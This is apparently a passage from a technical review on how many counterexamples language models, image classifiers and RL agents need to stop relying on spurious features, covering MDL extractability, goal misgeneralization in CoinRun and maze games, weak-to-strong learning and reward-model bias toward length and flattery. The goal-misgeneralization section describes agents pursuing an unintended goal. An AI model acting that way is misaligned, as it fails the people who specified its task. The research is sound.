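| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | ordinary training example |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | ordinary training example |
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no | training counterexample |
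| These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | test example |

Counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set. All the test sentences were counterexamples, and they followed different templates from the training sentences, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

The measure is the linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the correct labels on this test set. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the numbers of incorrect ones:

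score = (TP · TN − FP · FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither. If the model classifies a fraction a of each class correctly, the score is 2a − 1, so 95% accuracy gives 0.9.

The researchers used three learning rates and added nine control tasks, each with a single feature, to check that the models could extract it. That makes 13 · 3 · (9 + 20 · 4) = 3,471 fine-tuning runs. The table shows where the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule across all 20 tasks.

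| Pretraining text | Parameters | Share at the switch | Counterexamples in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | no complete switch by 1% | more than 100 |
| 10 million words | 125 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million words | 125 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion words | 125 million | between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion words | 125 million | already under way at 0% | – |

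The smallest models may have failed partly because they have fewer parameters. RoBERTa-base also differs from the others in the kind of text it was pretrained on, not just the amount, because its data included news and web pages as well as books and encyclopaedia articles. Because the training sets were all the same size, the thresholds could reflect either the share or the number of counterexamples.

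Most of the models passed the controls, including many with little pretraining. But models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the controls for the adjective and the "eager to" construction, and Warstadt and colleagues excluded such cases from the overall results. Models therefore learned to represent most of the linguistic features from a few million words, but only RoBERTa-base used them with any regularity when the training data didn't determine which feature to use. The biased image classifiers discussed earlier had a similar gap between the features they represented and the features they used.

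The required number also varied between tasks. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, whereas capitalisation was a very strong cue. When capitalisation competed with irregular verbs, the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models followed the verb rule reliably only when counterexamples made up 1% of the training data. RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or 10 examples in 10,000. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped relying on capitalisation but never learned the verb rule.

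### Measuring extractability

One way to predict such differences is to measure how easily a model can learn each feature. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses: the extractability of the core feature relative to that of the spurious feature, and the evidence against the spurious feature in the fine-tuning data.

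They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's value for every example to someone who has the inputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the examples into blocks, most of them larger than the one before.
2. Send the labels of the first block without compression, at one bit each if there are two possible values.
3. Train a classifier on the blocks already sent, and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
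4. Repeat until no labels remain, and add up the costs.

With n₁ examples in the first block and K possible values:

MDL = n₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum covers all the later examples, and p comes from the classifier trained on the preceding blocks. A low MDL means the feature is easy to extract.

Suppose there are 2,000 examples and two features, each with two possible values. If a classifier guesses the first feature's value for 20 examples and then gives the right value a probability of 99%, encoding all 2,000 values takes about 49 bits. If it guesses the second feature's value for 1,000 examples before reaching the same 99%, encoding them takes about 1,015 bits. Final accuracy is the same for both features, but the first is about 20 times as extractable.

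*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applies this measure to a linear classifier on a model's internal features. It also divides the code length of the uncompressed labels by the MDL to get a compression score, where a higher score means the feature is more extractable. Lovering and colleagues instead let the whole model adapt while it learns the feature, so their version measures how quickly fine-tuning can reach a feature, even if a linear classifier couldn't yet read it.

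Dividing the spurious feature's minimum description length (MDL) by the core feature's shows which is easier to extract. A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier.

They first tested the idea on a small network without pretraining, which had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors when only 0.1% of the training examples (200 of 200,000) were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network still failed when counterexamples made up a large part of the training set.

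The MDL of the harder feature was about 398,000 bits, twice the length of the 200,000 uncompressed labels, because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks. MDL clearly separates easy features from hard ones here, but it is less reliable for ranking the hard ones.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 tasks, starting with 2,000 examples each. In one task, the core feature is subject-verb agreement, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb. A counterexample has the singular noun but the wrong verb form, "wounds".

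Across tasks, models needed a smaller share of counterexamples to classify the test sentences almost perfectly when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the core feature was the easier of the two to extract, models often learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

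This is stronger evidence that extractability predicts the number of counterexamples needed than that it explains it. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. They also estimated the core feature's MDL by training the model to separate ordinary positive examples from counterexamples, which is much the same distinction the fine-tuned model has to learn. Because the test sentences never had the core feature without the spurious one, a model that required both could have scored perfectly.

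*Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts different terms for the two quantities: predictivity, the probability that a feature agrees with the label, and availability, how easily a model can extract and use the feature. In a two-class task, the predictivity of a spurious feature is one minus the bias-conflicting share. Availability has no agreed measure. Researchers have used, among others, the shape of the decision boundary, the number of parameters needed, and how well a linear classifier can decode the feature before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the MDL ratio to reinforcement learning, which the next section covers.

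### Two kinds of counterexample

A counterexample can have the spurious feature without the core feature, or the core feature without the spurious one. In Waterbirds, if the task is to detect waterbirds, a landbird on water is spurious-only and a waterbird on land is core-only. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) added the two kinds separately to 200,000 number sequences, with up to 100,000 of each. They trained 1,191 small networks, all without pretraining.

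Training examples of each kind mainly improved accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Across all runs, adding spurious-only examples did not significantly affect accuracy on core-only examples. For the hardest core feature, two adjacent identical numbers, no quantity of spurious-only examples improved accuracy on core-only ones when the training set contained at most ten core-only examples.

Small additions often did harm. With up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the data, accuracy rose on core-only sequences but fell or stayed flat on sequences with neither feature. The networks had started with the rule "positive if there is a 2, otherwise negative". They now predicted "positive" more often for sequences without a 2, whether or not the core feature was present. Similarly, a Waterbirds model could label more land photographs "waterbird" regardless of the bird, which would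 raise accuracy on waterbirds on land without improving how well it recognizes birds. All the accuracies rose together only with larger additions.

A developer who tests only the kind of example they just added could therefore mistake a change in the default answer for real learning. This is a practical risk in language tasks because a program can generate sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, while pairs with the same meaning and few words in common probably need human writers.

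Warstadt and colleagues used both kinds of counterexample, which may be one reason so few were enough. Jha and colleagues never changed the size of the initial dataset, so they could not tell whether their turning point depends on the number of counterexamples or on their share.

### Counterexamples already in the data

Ordinary datasets often contain a few counterexamples by accident, and pretrained models seem to depend on them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined two large datasets in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. One is the full version of MultiNLI, with 393,000 sentence pairs. The spurious feature this time is shared words, because a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. The other is QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether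 two questions mean the same thing.

In 727 MultiNLI pairs (0.2%), the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not entail it. In 247 QQP pairs (0.07%), the two questions use the same words in a different order and differ in meaning. Most other pairs lack this word overlap, so these percentages understate the evidence against relying on it. Lovering and colleagues cite a count in which about 10% of the MultiNLI training pairs with overlapping words were counterexamples.

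The table shows accuracy on ordinary test data and on two challenge sets, HANS and PAWS, in which shared words are misleading.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
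| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining and larger models helped greatly on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. To test whether the gain on HANS came from the counterexamples, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs in which one sentence did not follow from the other, starting with those that shared the most words. Once the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models did about as badly as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change the pretrained models' accuracy.

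PAWS probably needs more counterexamples because its core feature is harder to learn. Models fine-tuned directly on each challenge set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but their accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90% with all 11,990 training examples. PAWS sentences are longer, and a pair may differ only in whether "rich" or "poor" comes first.

Training BERT-base on QQP and related datasets at the same time raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. But the gain depended on the counterexamples in QQP. Removing 228 of them (0.06% of the dataset) lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

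Longer fine-tuning also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary data levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on the challenge sets rose until about the tenth. The training loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. BERT continued to generalise from its rare examples at this stage, whereas large image classifiers tended to memorise theirs. Tu and colleagues leave the reason open.

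They conclude that pretraining helps models learn from rare patterns but does not let them extrapolate to unseen ones. This seems to conflict with the results for RoBERTa-base, which sometimes followed the linguistic rule without any counterexamples. Differences in extractability could reconcile the results. Finding a verb that ends in "-ing" is much easier than judging whether one sentence follows from another, which requires grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world. Pretraining may therefore remove the need for counterexamples in the first task but only reduce it in the second.

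### Why pretraining might reduce the number

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a theoretical explanation of how pretraining helps with spurious words. A model that learns to fill in hidden words must estimate each word from its context, including a word that later turns out to be spurious. This reduces its reliance on that word during fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base often disregarded "the", which fits this account, but models pretrained in the same way on less text did not, so the amount of text must matter too.

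Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse a more general mechanism in a simple linear network. The network's coefficient for each feature is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Pretraining enlarges the first-layer weights of useful features, so fine-tuning can reuse these features cheaply. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, one type of initialisation leads to the solution that minimises

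Σ β²/|P|

where β is a feature's coefficient after fine-tuning and P is its coefficient after pretraining. Features with a large P are cheap to use.

This penalty can be combined with the earlier memorisation argument to estimate how many counterexamples a model would need. Suppose the core and spurious features are each +1 or −1, with pretrained coefficients P_c and P_s. To fit the bias-aligned examples, their new coefficients must add up to 1. Let s be the spurious one. On each of m counterexamples, the output is then too low by 2s, and the model can memorise the difference at a cost of (2s)²/σ², where σ² measures how easily noise identifies individual examples. The total cost is

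(1 − s)²/P_c + s²/P_s + 4m · s²/σ²

and the minimum is at

s = (1/P_c)/(1/P_c + 1/P_s + 4m/σ²)

With σ² = 100:

| P_c (core) | P_s (spurious) | s without counterexamples | Counterexamples needed for s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | about 31 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | about 219 |

In this toy model, pretraining that strengthens the core feature sharply reduces the number of counterexamples needed, and enough of it reduces the number to zero. Pretraining that strengthens the spurious feature makes the model rely on that feature much more at first, but only slightly increases the number of counterexamples needed to correct this. The absolute numbers depend on the arbitrary value of σ².

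Anguita and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can favour features from pretraining or solutions that use only a few features, but can't fully do both. A network that strongly favours its pretrained features is at a disadvantage if the new task needs a feature that it didn't learn in pretraining. The relative size of the initial weights in different layers controls this balance. In a ResNet pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others, making the earlier layers' weights smaller at the start of pretraining improved accuracy. That experiment tested ordinary generalisation, so it doesn't show whether the change affects the number of counterexamples needed.

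### Larger language models

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The largest has 560 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base. They compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
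- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from responses marked individually as good or bad.

The researchers introduced a spurious pattern into 10% or 90% of the training pairs. For example, good answers to questions about a document might always contain a date while bad ones never do. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Pattern in the good responses | SFT | DPO | KTO |
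|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| | answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document | certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| | a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| | answer late in the document | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
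| | always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Following instructions | only three allowed words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In two further instruction tasks, most scores were too close to zero to show an effect.

A stronger correlation often did no harm. The largest drop came from training on "no answer", which teaches the model a wrong response more than a shortcut to the right one. Larger model size did not reduce this drop. Under supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, and the smallest model fell from 44.2% to 12.2%.

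Shuieh and colleagues describe the preference methods, DPO and KTO, as more robust in arithmetic. Both are more accurate than supervised fine-tuning at both frequencies of the spurious pattern, but only supervised fine-tuning clearly improves when the pattern becomes more common. On questions about documents, DPO's accuracy stays between 28% and 31% regardless of the training data. This may be because DPO changed the models very little, since it used one pass and a low learning rate, while supervised fine-tuning used three passes and a higher rate. Each combination of model, method and dataset was also run only once, so small differences may be noise.

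These percentages do not translate into bias-conflicting shares, because at the 90% level the other 10% of pairs may lack the pattern without contradicting it. The study therefore tests at a larger scale one early expectation, that a stronger correlation does more harm, which held in only some tasks. It does not test how extractability or the amount of pretraining affects the number of counterexamples needed. The results on those two effects come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

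*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studies models that learn a task from ambiguous examples in the prompt. It notes that extractability does not carry over straightforwardly to this setting, so these models may need a different measure. It also reports that a written instruction can steer which feature a model uses, and that this works particularly well with models trained to follow instructions. For these models, stating the intended rule may partly replace counterexamples.

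The experiments with large vision-language models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, described earlier, come closer to varying the amount of corrective data, but they do not test the shares of 1% or less at which RoBERTa switched.

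## Do the same effects appear in reinforcement learning and in learning from a model's labels?

In reinforcement learning, as in classification, models tend to follow the spurious feature when bias-conflicting examples are rare, and they need more of these examples when the core feature is hard to extract. When a student model learns from a teacher model's labels, however, adding bias-conflicting examples can make the student worse if the teacher relies on the spurious feature. There is less evidence on models of human preference, because most studies test a remedy without varying the share of bias-conflicting examples.

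### Fine-tuning a language model with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards for its actions rather than correct answers to copy. A bias-conflicting example is then a situation where following the spurious feature earns less reward than following the core feature.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue the openings of film reviews. They rewarded the model for positive text if the prompt had the core feature and for negative text if it did not. A second model scored how positive the text was.

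In one task, the core feature is the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature is an "A" at the start. "A film review:" has both features and "Movie review:" has neither. "A movie review:" has only the spurious feature, so it is bias-conflicting. The researchers varied the share of such prompts in a training set of 24,576. They used prompts with only the core feature, such as "Film review:", only for testing.

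The table shows the share at which the model earned a high reward on new spurious-only prompts. An MDL ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio | Share needed | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even number of spaces near the start | a dash in front | 0.19 | 50% | about 12,300 |
| high rating out of ten | the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% | about 1,230 |
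| "film", not "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% | about 250 |
| $ sign, after any # sign | # sign | 1.33 | none | 0 |
| $ sign, before any # sign | # sign | 1.58 | none | 0 |
| a dash in front | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none | 0 |

The order matches what Lovering and colleagues' work on supervised fine-tuning would predict. But the ratio predicts the exact share poorly. It is nearly the same for the second and third tasks, yet one needed five times as many bias-conflicting prompts as the other.

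The 50% figure may not mean that the model learned to count spaces. At high shares in this task, its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, a policy that earns a high reward on every spurious-only prompt.

The design of the training set makes this policy attractive. If c is the bias-conflicting share, the remaining prompts are split equally between those with both features and those with neither. Two simple rules then give the right tone on these fractions of the training prompts:

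- Follow the spurious feature: 1 − c
- Always write negative text: (1 + c)/2

The second rule is right on more prompts than the spurious rule once the share c exceeds one third. When c is 50%, it is right on 75% of the prompts, compared with 50% for the spurious rule. When the total number of prompts is fixed, adding spurious-only prompts also makes the core feature rarer, so the model has fewer chances to learn it.

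Results on core-only prompts were mixed. In the rating task, the reward on these prompts rose with the share of spurious-only prompts. When the core feature was a dash in front, the reward was high even without spurious-only prompts. In most of the other tasks, adding more of them did not reliably help. One reason may be that a model can satisfy every training prompt by writing positive text only when both features are present. That rule is consistent with any number of spurious-only prompts, though a single core-only prompt would contradict it. Jha and colleagues' classifiers also had difficulty transferring from one kind of counterexample to the other.

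Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would not use such a model. Their results may therefore understate how often reinforcement learning fails at a given share.

In a second experiment, a small network without pretraining had to produce rising or falling sequences of digits. When the core and spurious features were equally easy to extract, it earned more than 90% of the maximum reward with 10% bias-conflicting examples. It needed a substantially larger share when the core feature was whether the first and last digits matched. Reward varied more than accuracy did in the supervised version of these tasks.

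### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In a game, the spurious feature can be a place or an object that usually coincides with the source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

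They then trained agents with different fractions of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels missed the coin far less often, and larger fractions reduced the failures further. The true bias-conflicting share is slightly below 2%, because some randomly placed coins land near the usual place or directly in the agent's path.

An agent can also pick up coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right still collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, only 3.63 points above the study's baseline. To allow for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents collected the coin slightly more often than this even when no coins were randomly placed in training.

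Two other experiments changed how far the reward moved instead of how often. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by contrast, CoinRun agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In both designs, most training levels gave some evidence against relying on the usual location, but a small displacement is weak evidence if the agent reaches the reward anyway.

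The agent may also learn more than one spurious feature. It is trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. A level can contradict "go to the wall" without contradicting "go right", so one kind of bias-conflicting level might not correct both.

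### Searching for the rare levels

A developer could raise the bias-conflicting share by having the training process search for levels where the agent does badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels. The study varied the bias-conflicting share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed.

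| Game | Intended goal | Spurious goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

A program generates new levels throughout training, so these failures do not come from memorising a few exceptions. Longer training also shows the agent more bias-conflicting levels without changing their share. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training made agents only slightly more robust, which suggests that the share of bias-conflicting levels mattered more than their number.

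A low share is dangerous because an agent can pursue the spurious goal and still meet the criterion for ending training. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels are bias-conflicting. An agent that always pursues the spurious goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so it meets the criterion if training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that failure is possible at such a share but not that it will happen.

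Their alternative is based on regret, which for each level is

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward

An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent in the example gets no reward on bias-conflicting levels, its regret there can be as high as 1, so the adversary would choose only those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

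Real adversaries must first find the levels. The simpler method tested, PLR, samples levels from the ordinary mix and stores the ones with the highest estimated regret for use in training. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes never turned a bias-aligned level into a bias-conflicting one.

Both methods usually raised the share of bias-conflicting levels far above that of the underlying mix. In Cheese in the Corner, every version learned the intended goal at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. The best version was ACCEL with exact regret, which a program computed by solving each maze. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%. In further tests, ACCEL could succeed even when the original mix had no bias-conflicting levels, as long as its changes to levels could create them.

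When no maze-solving program is available, the method has to estimate the best achievable reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has received there. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The bias-conflicting levels have many keys and few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high reward by chance. The estimated regret is then too low, and the adversary does not select the levels that the agent most needs to train on.

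Selecting levels by regret resembles error-based methods such as JTT, but those methods also select mislabelled examples. Regret avoids a similar problem with unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret because no agent could do better. This advantage depends on a good estimate of the best achievable reward. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume but a developer may not have.

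### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A strong pretrained model that learns from a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this effect when either model's training data is biased. Two shares of bias-conflicting examples matter here: ℓ, in the labelled data used to train the teacher, and u, in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

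They used Waterbirds, BFFHQ, BG-COCO (cats and dogs pasted onto indoor and outdoor scenes) and ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object with typical or random backgrounds). They formed ten teacher-student pairs from five pretrained image networks and trained only each network's final layer. They kept the number of unlabelled images constant while varying u.

The table shows the number of pairs in which the student's gain over its teacher changed in the expected direction. The balanced teachers had ℓ = 50%, and the biased ones had the dataset's usual share.

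| Dataset | Usual share | Balanced teacher, raising u helps: average accuracy | Worst group | Biased teacher, raising u harms: average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 | – |

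For balanced teachers, u rose from zero to 50% on Waterbirds and BG-COCO, to 23% on BFFHQ and to 40% on ImageNet-9. For biased teachers, it rose from the usual share to 50%. The ImageNet-9 figures understate the change because Liu and colleagues count a set with random backgrounds as 50%, although about 89% of its images are bias-conflicting if the nine classes are equally common.

The teacher stays the same as u changes, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. Students of biased teachers were still more accurate than their teachers on average when the students' data had the same bias. They usually did worse as the data became more balanced, the opposite of what happens with correct labels.

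Liu and colleagues explain this with a linear regression model. Suppose that the test data is balanced, unlabelled data is plentiful, and the teacher and student represent the groups in completely different ways. Leaving out a common factor, their formulas become

teacher's error = d + M · (½ − ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + M · (u − ℓ)²

where M measures how clearly the teacher's features separate the groups, and d, which is at least 2, grows with the number of features the teacher uses to represent them. With d = 2 and M = 10:

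| Teacher's share ℓ | Student's share u | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The student does best when the share of bias-conflicting examples in the unlabelled images (u) matches the share in the teacher's training data (ℓ). In this model, the teacher's rule varies with the background and is most precise at the average mix of backgrounds in its training data. A student that represents backgrounds differently can't copy this variation, so it learns the average of the teacher's rule over the unlabelled images. When u equals ℓ, that average falls where the teacher is most precise. When the teacher and student represent the groups more similarly, the best value of u can move away from ℓ.

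The theory fits a teacher that has too little data better than one that has settled on a shortcut, because with unlimited labelled data the teacher in the model would make no errors at any ℓ above zero. A more direct explanation for classifiers is that a teacher that relies on the background labels a waterbird on land "landbird", so the image no longer contradicts the background rule.

Suppose a teacher model labels 97% of bias-aligned images correctly but only 60% of bias-conflicting ones. If 5% of the images are bias-conflicting, about 5% of the student's labels are wrong. If 50% are, about 21% of the labels are wrong, and nearly all of the wrong labels match the background. The larger share gives the student more correctly labelled bias-conflicting images, but also many more wrong labels that reinforce the shortcut.

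Liu and colleagues therefore retrain the student on the images it is most confident about, using the generalised cross-entropy loss. Learning from Failure uses this loss to make a model more biased, but here it limits the influence of wrong labels. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data balanced, the confident images included fewer bias-conflicting ones, so the selection lowered u. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points compared with retraining on all the images. Discarding bias-conflicting examples can thus help a rare group if those examples have unreliable labels.

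### Preference data

Developers often train language models with a reward model, also called a preference model, which scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model chose one and rejected the other. A pair is bias-conflicting if the rejected answer has more of the spurious feature, such as length or flattery. If both answers have the feature equally, the pair gives no evidence for or against it.

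*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar figures for length, in one mixed preference dataset and in pairs where a larger Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The table converts these figures to bias-conflicting shares among the pairs that differ in the feature.

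| Preference data | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting share |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | list format | 34.5% |
| Skywork | jargon | 45.6% |
| Olmo 2 preference mix | length | about 45% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion over 0.6 billion parameters | length | about 18% |

These shares are much higher than the 5% or less in most image benchmarks, yet reward models still overvalue such features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured this by having a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

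Skew in the training data probably doesn't fully explain the bias, since jargon was almost balanced in that data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train reward models on data with different degrees of skew, so they show that skew and bias occur together but not how the bias depends on the skew.

They did test a remedy. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and in two cases added 250 ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the majority of human judges.

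| Feature | Preference for the feature | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List format | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The models had not overvalued flattery or lists relative to people, so the remedy made them undervalue both. This is a predictable risk of the design because the new pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, and a model can fit those pairs by learning to penalize lists rather than ignore them.

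Some of the improvement could also come from additional training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) controls for this by comparing similar rewritten pairs with an equal amount of ordinary preference data, and reports that the targeted pairs are effective. Neither experiment varies the number of new pairs, so they don't show how many a developer needs.

Balancing can also remove useful information, as it did for the Amazon reviews discussed earlier. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an earlier study found that balancing preference data by length reduced the link between length and reward. But the balancing also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted a longer answer.

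### Varying the mix of preferences

Other researchers add an artificial cue, which lets them control the mix. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a flattering phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the phrase is added to each answer independently, 64% of pairs have it only in the chosen answer and 4% only in the rejected one. About 6% of the pairs in which only one answer has the phrase are then bias-conflicting. But the experiment compares methods at only this one mix.

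*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varies the proportion of training answers that begin with "Yes, you are right." A standard reward model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, especially when that proportion was high. Changing how common the phrase is does not necessarily change how often it misleads.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, directly varied the amount of corrective data. They added ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, and picked each winner at random. On average, half of the ties are bias-conflicting, so together they favor neither value of a spurious feature. Ties should therefore be less likely than one-sided pairs to teach a model to avoid the feature.

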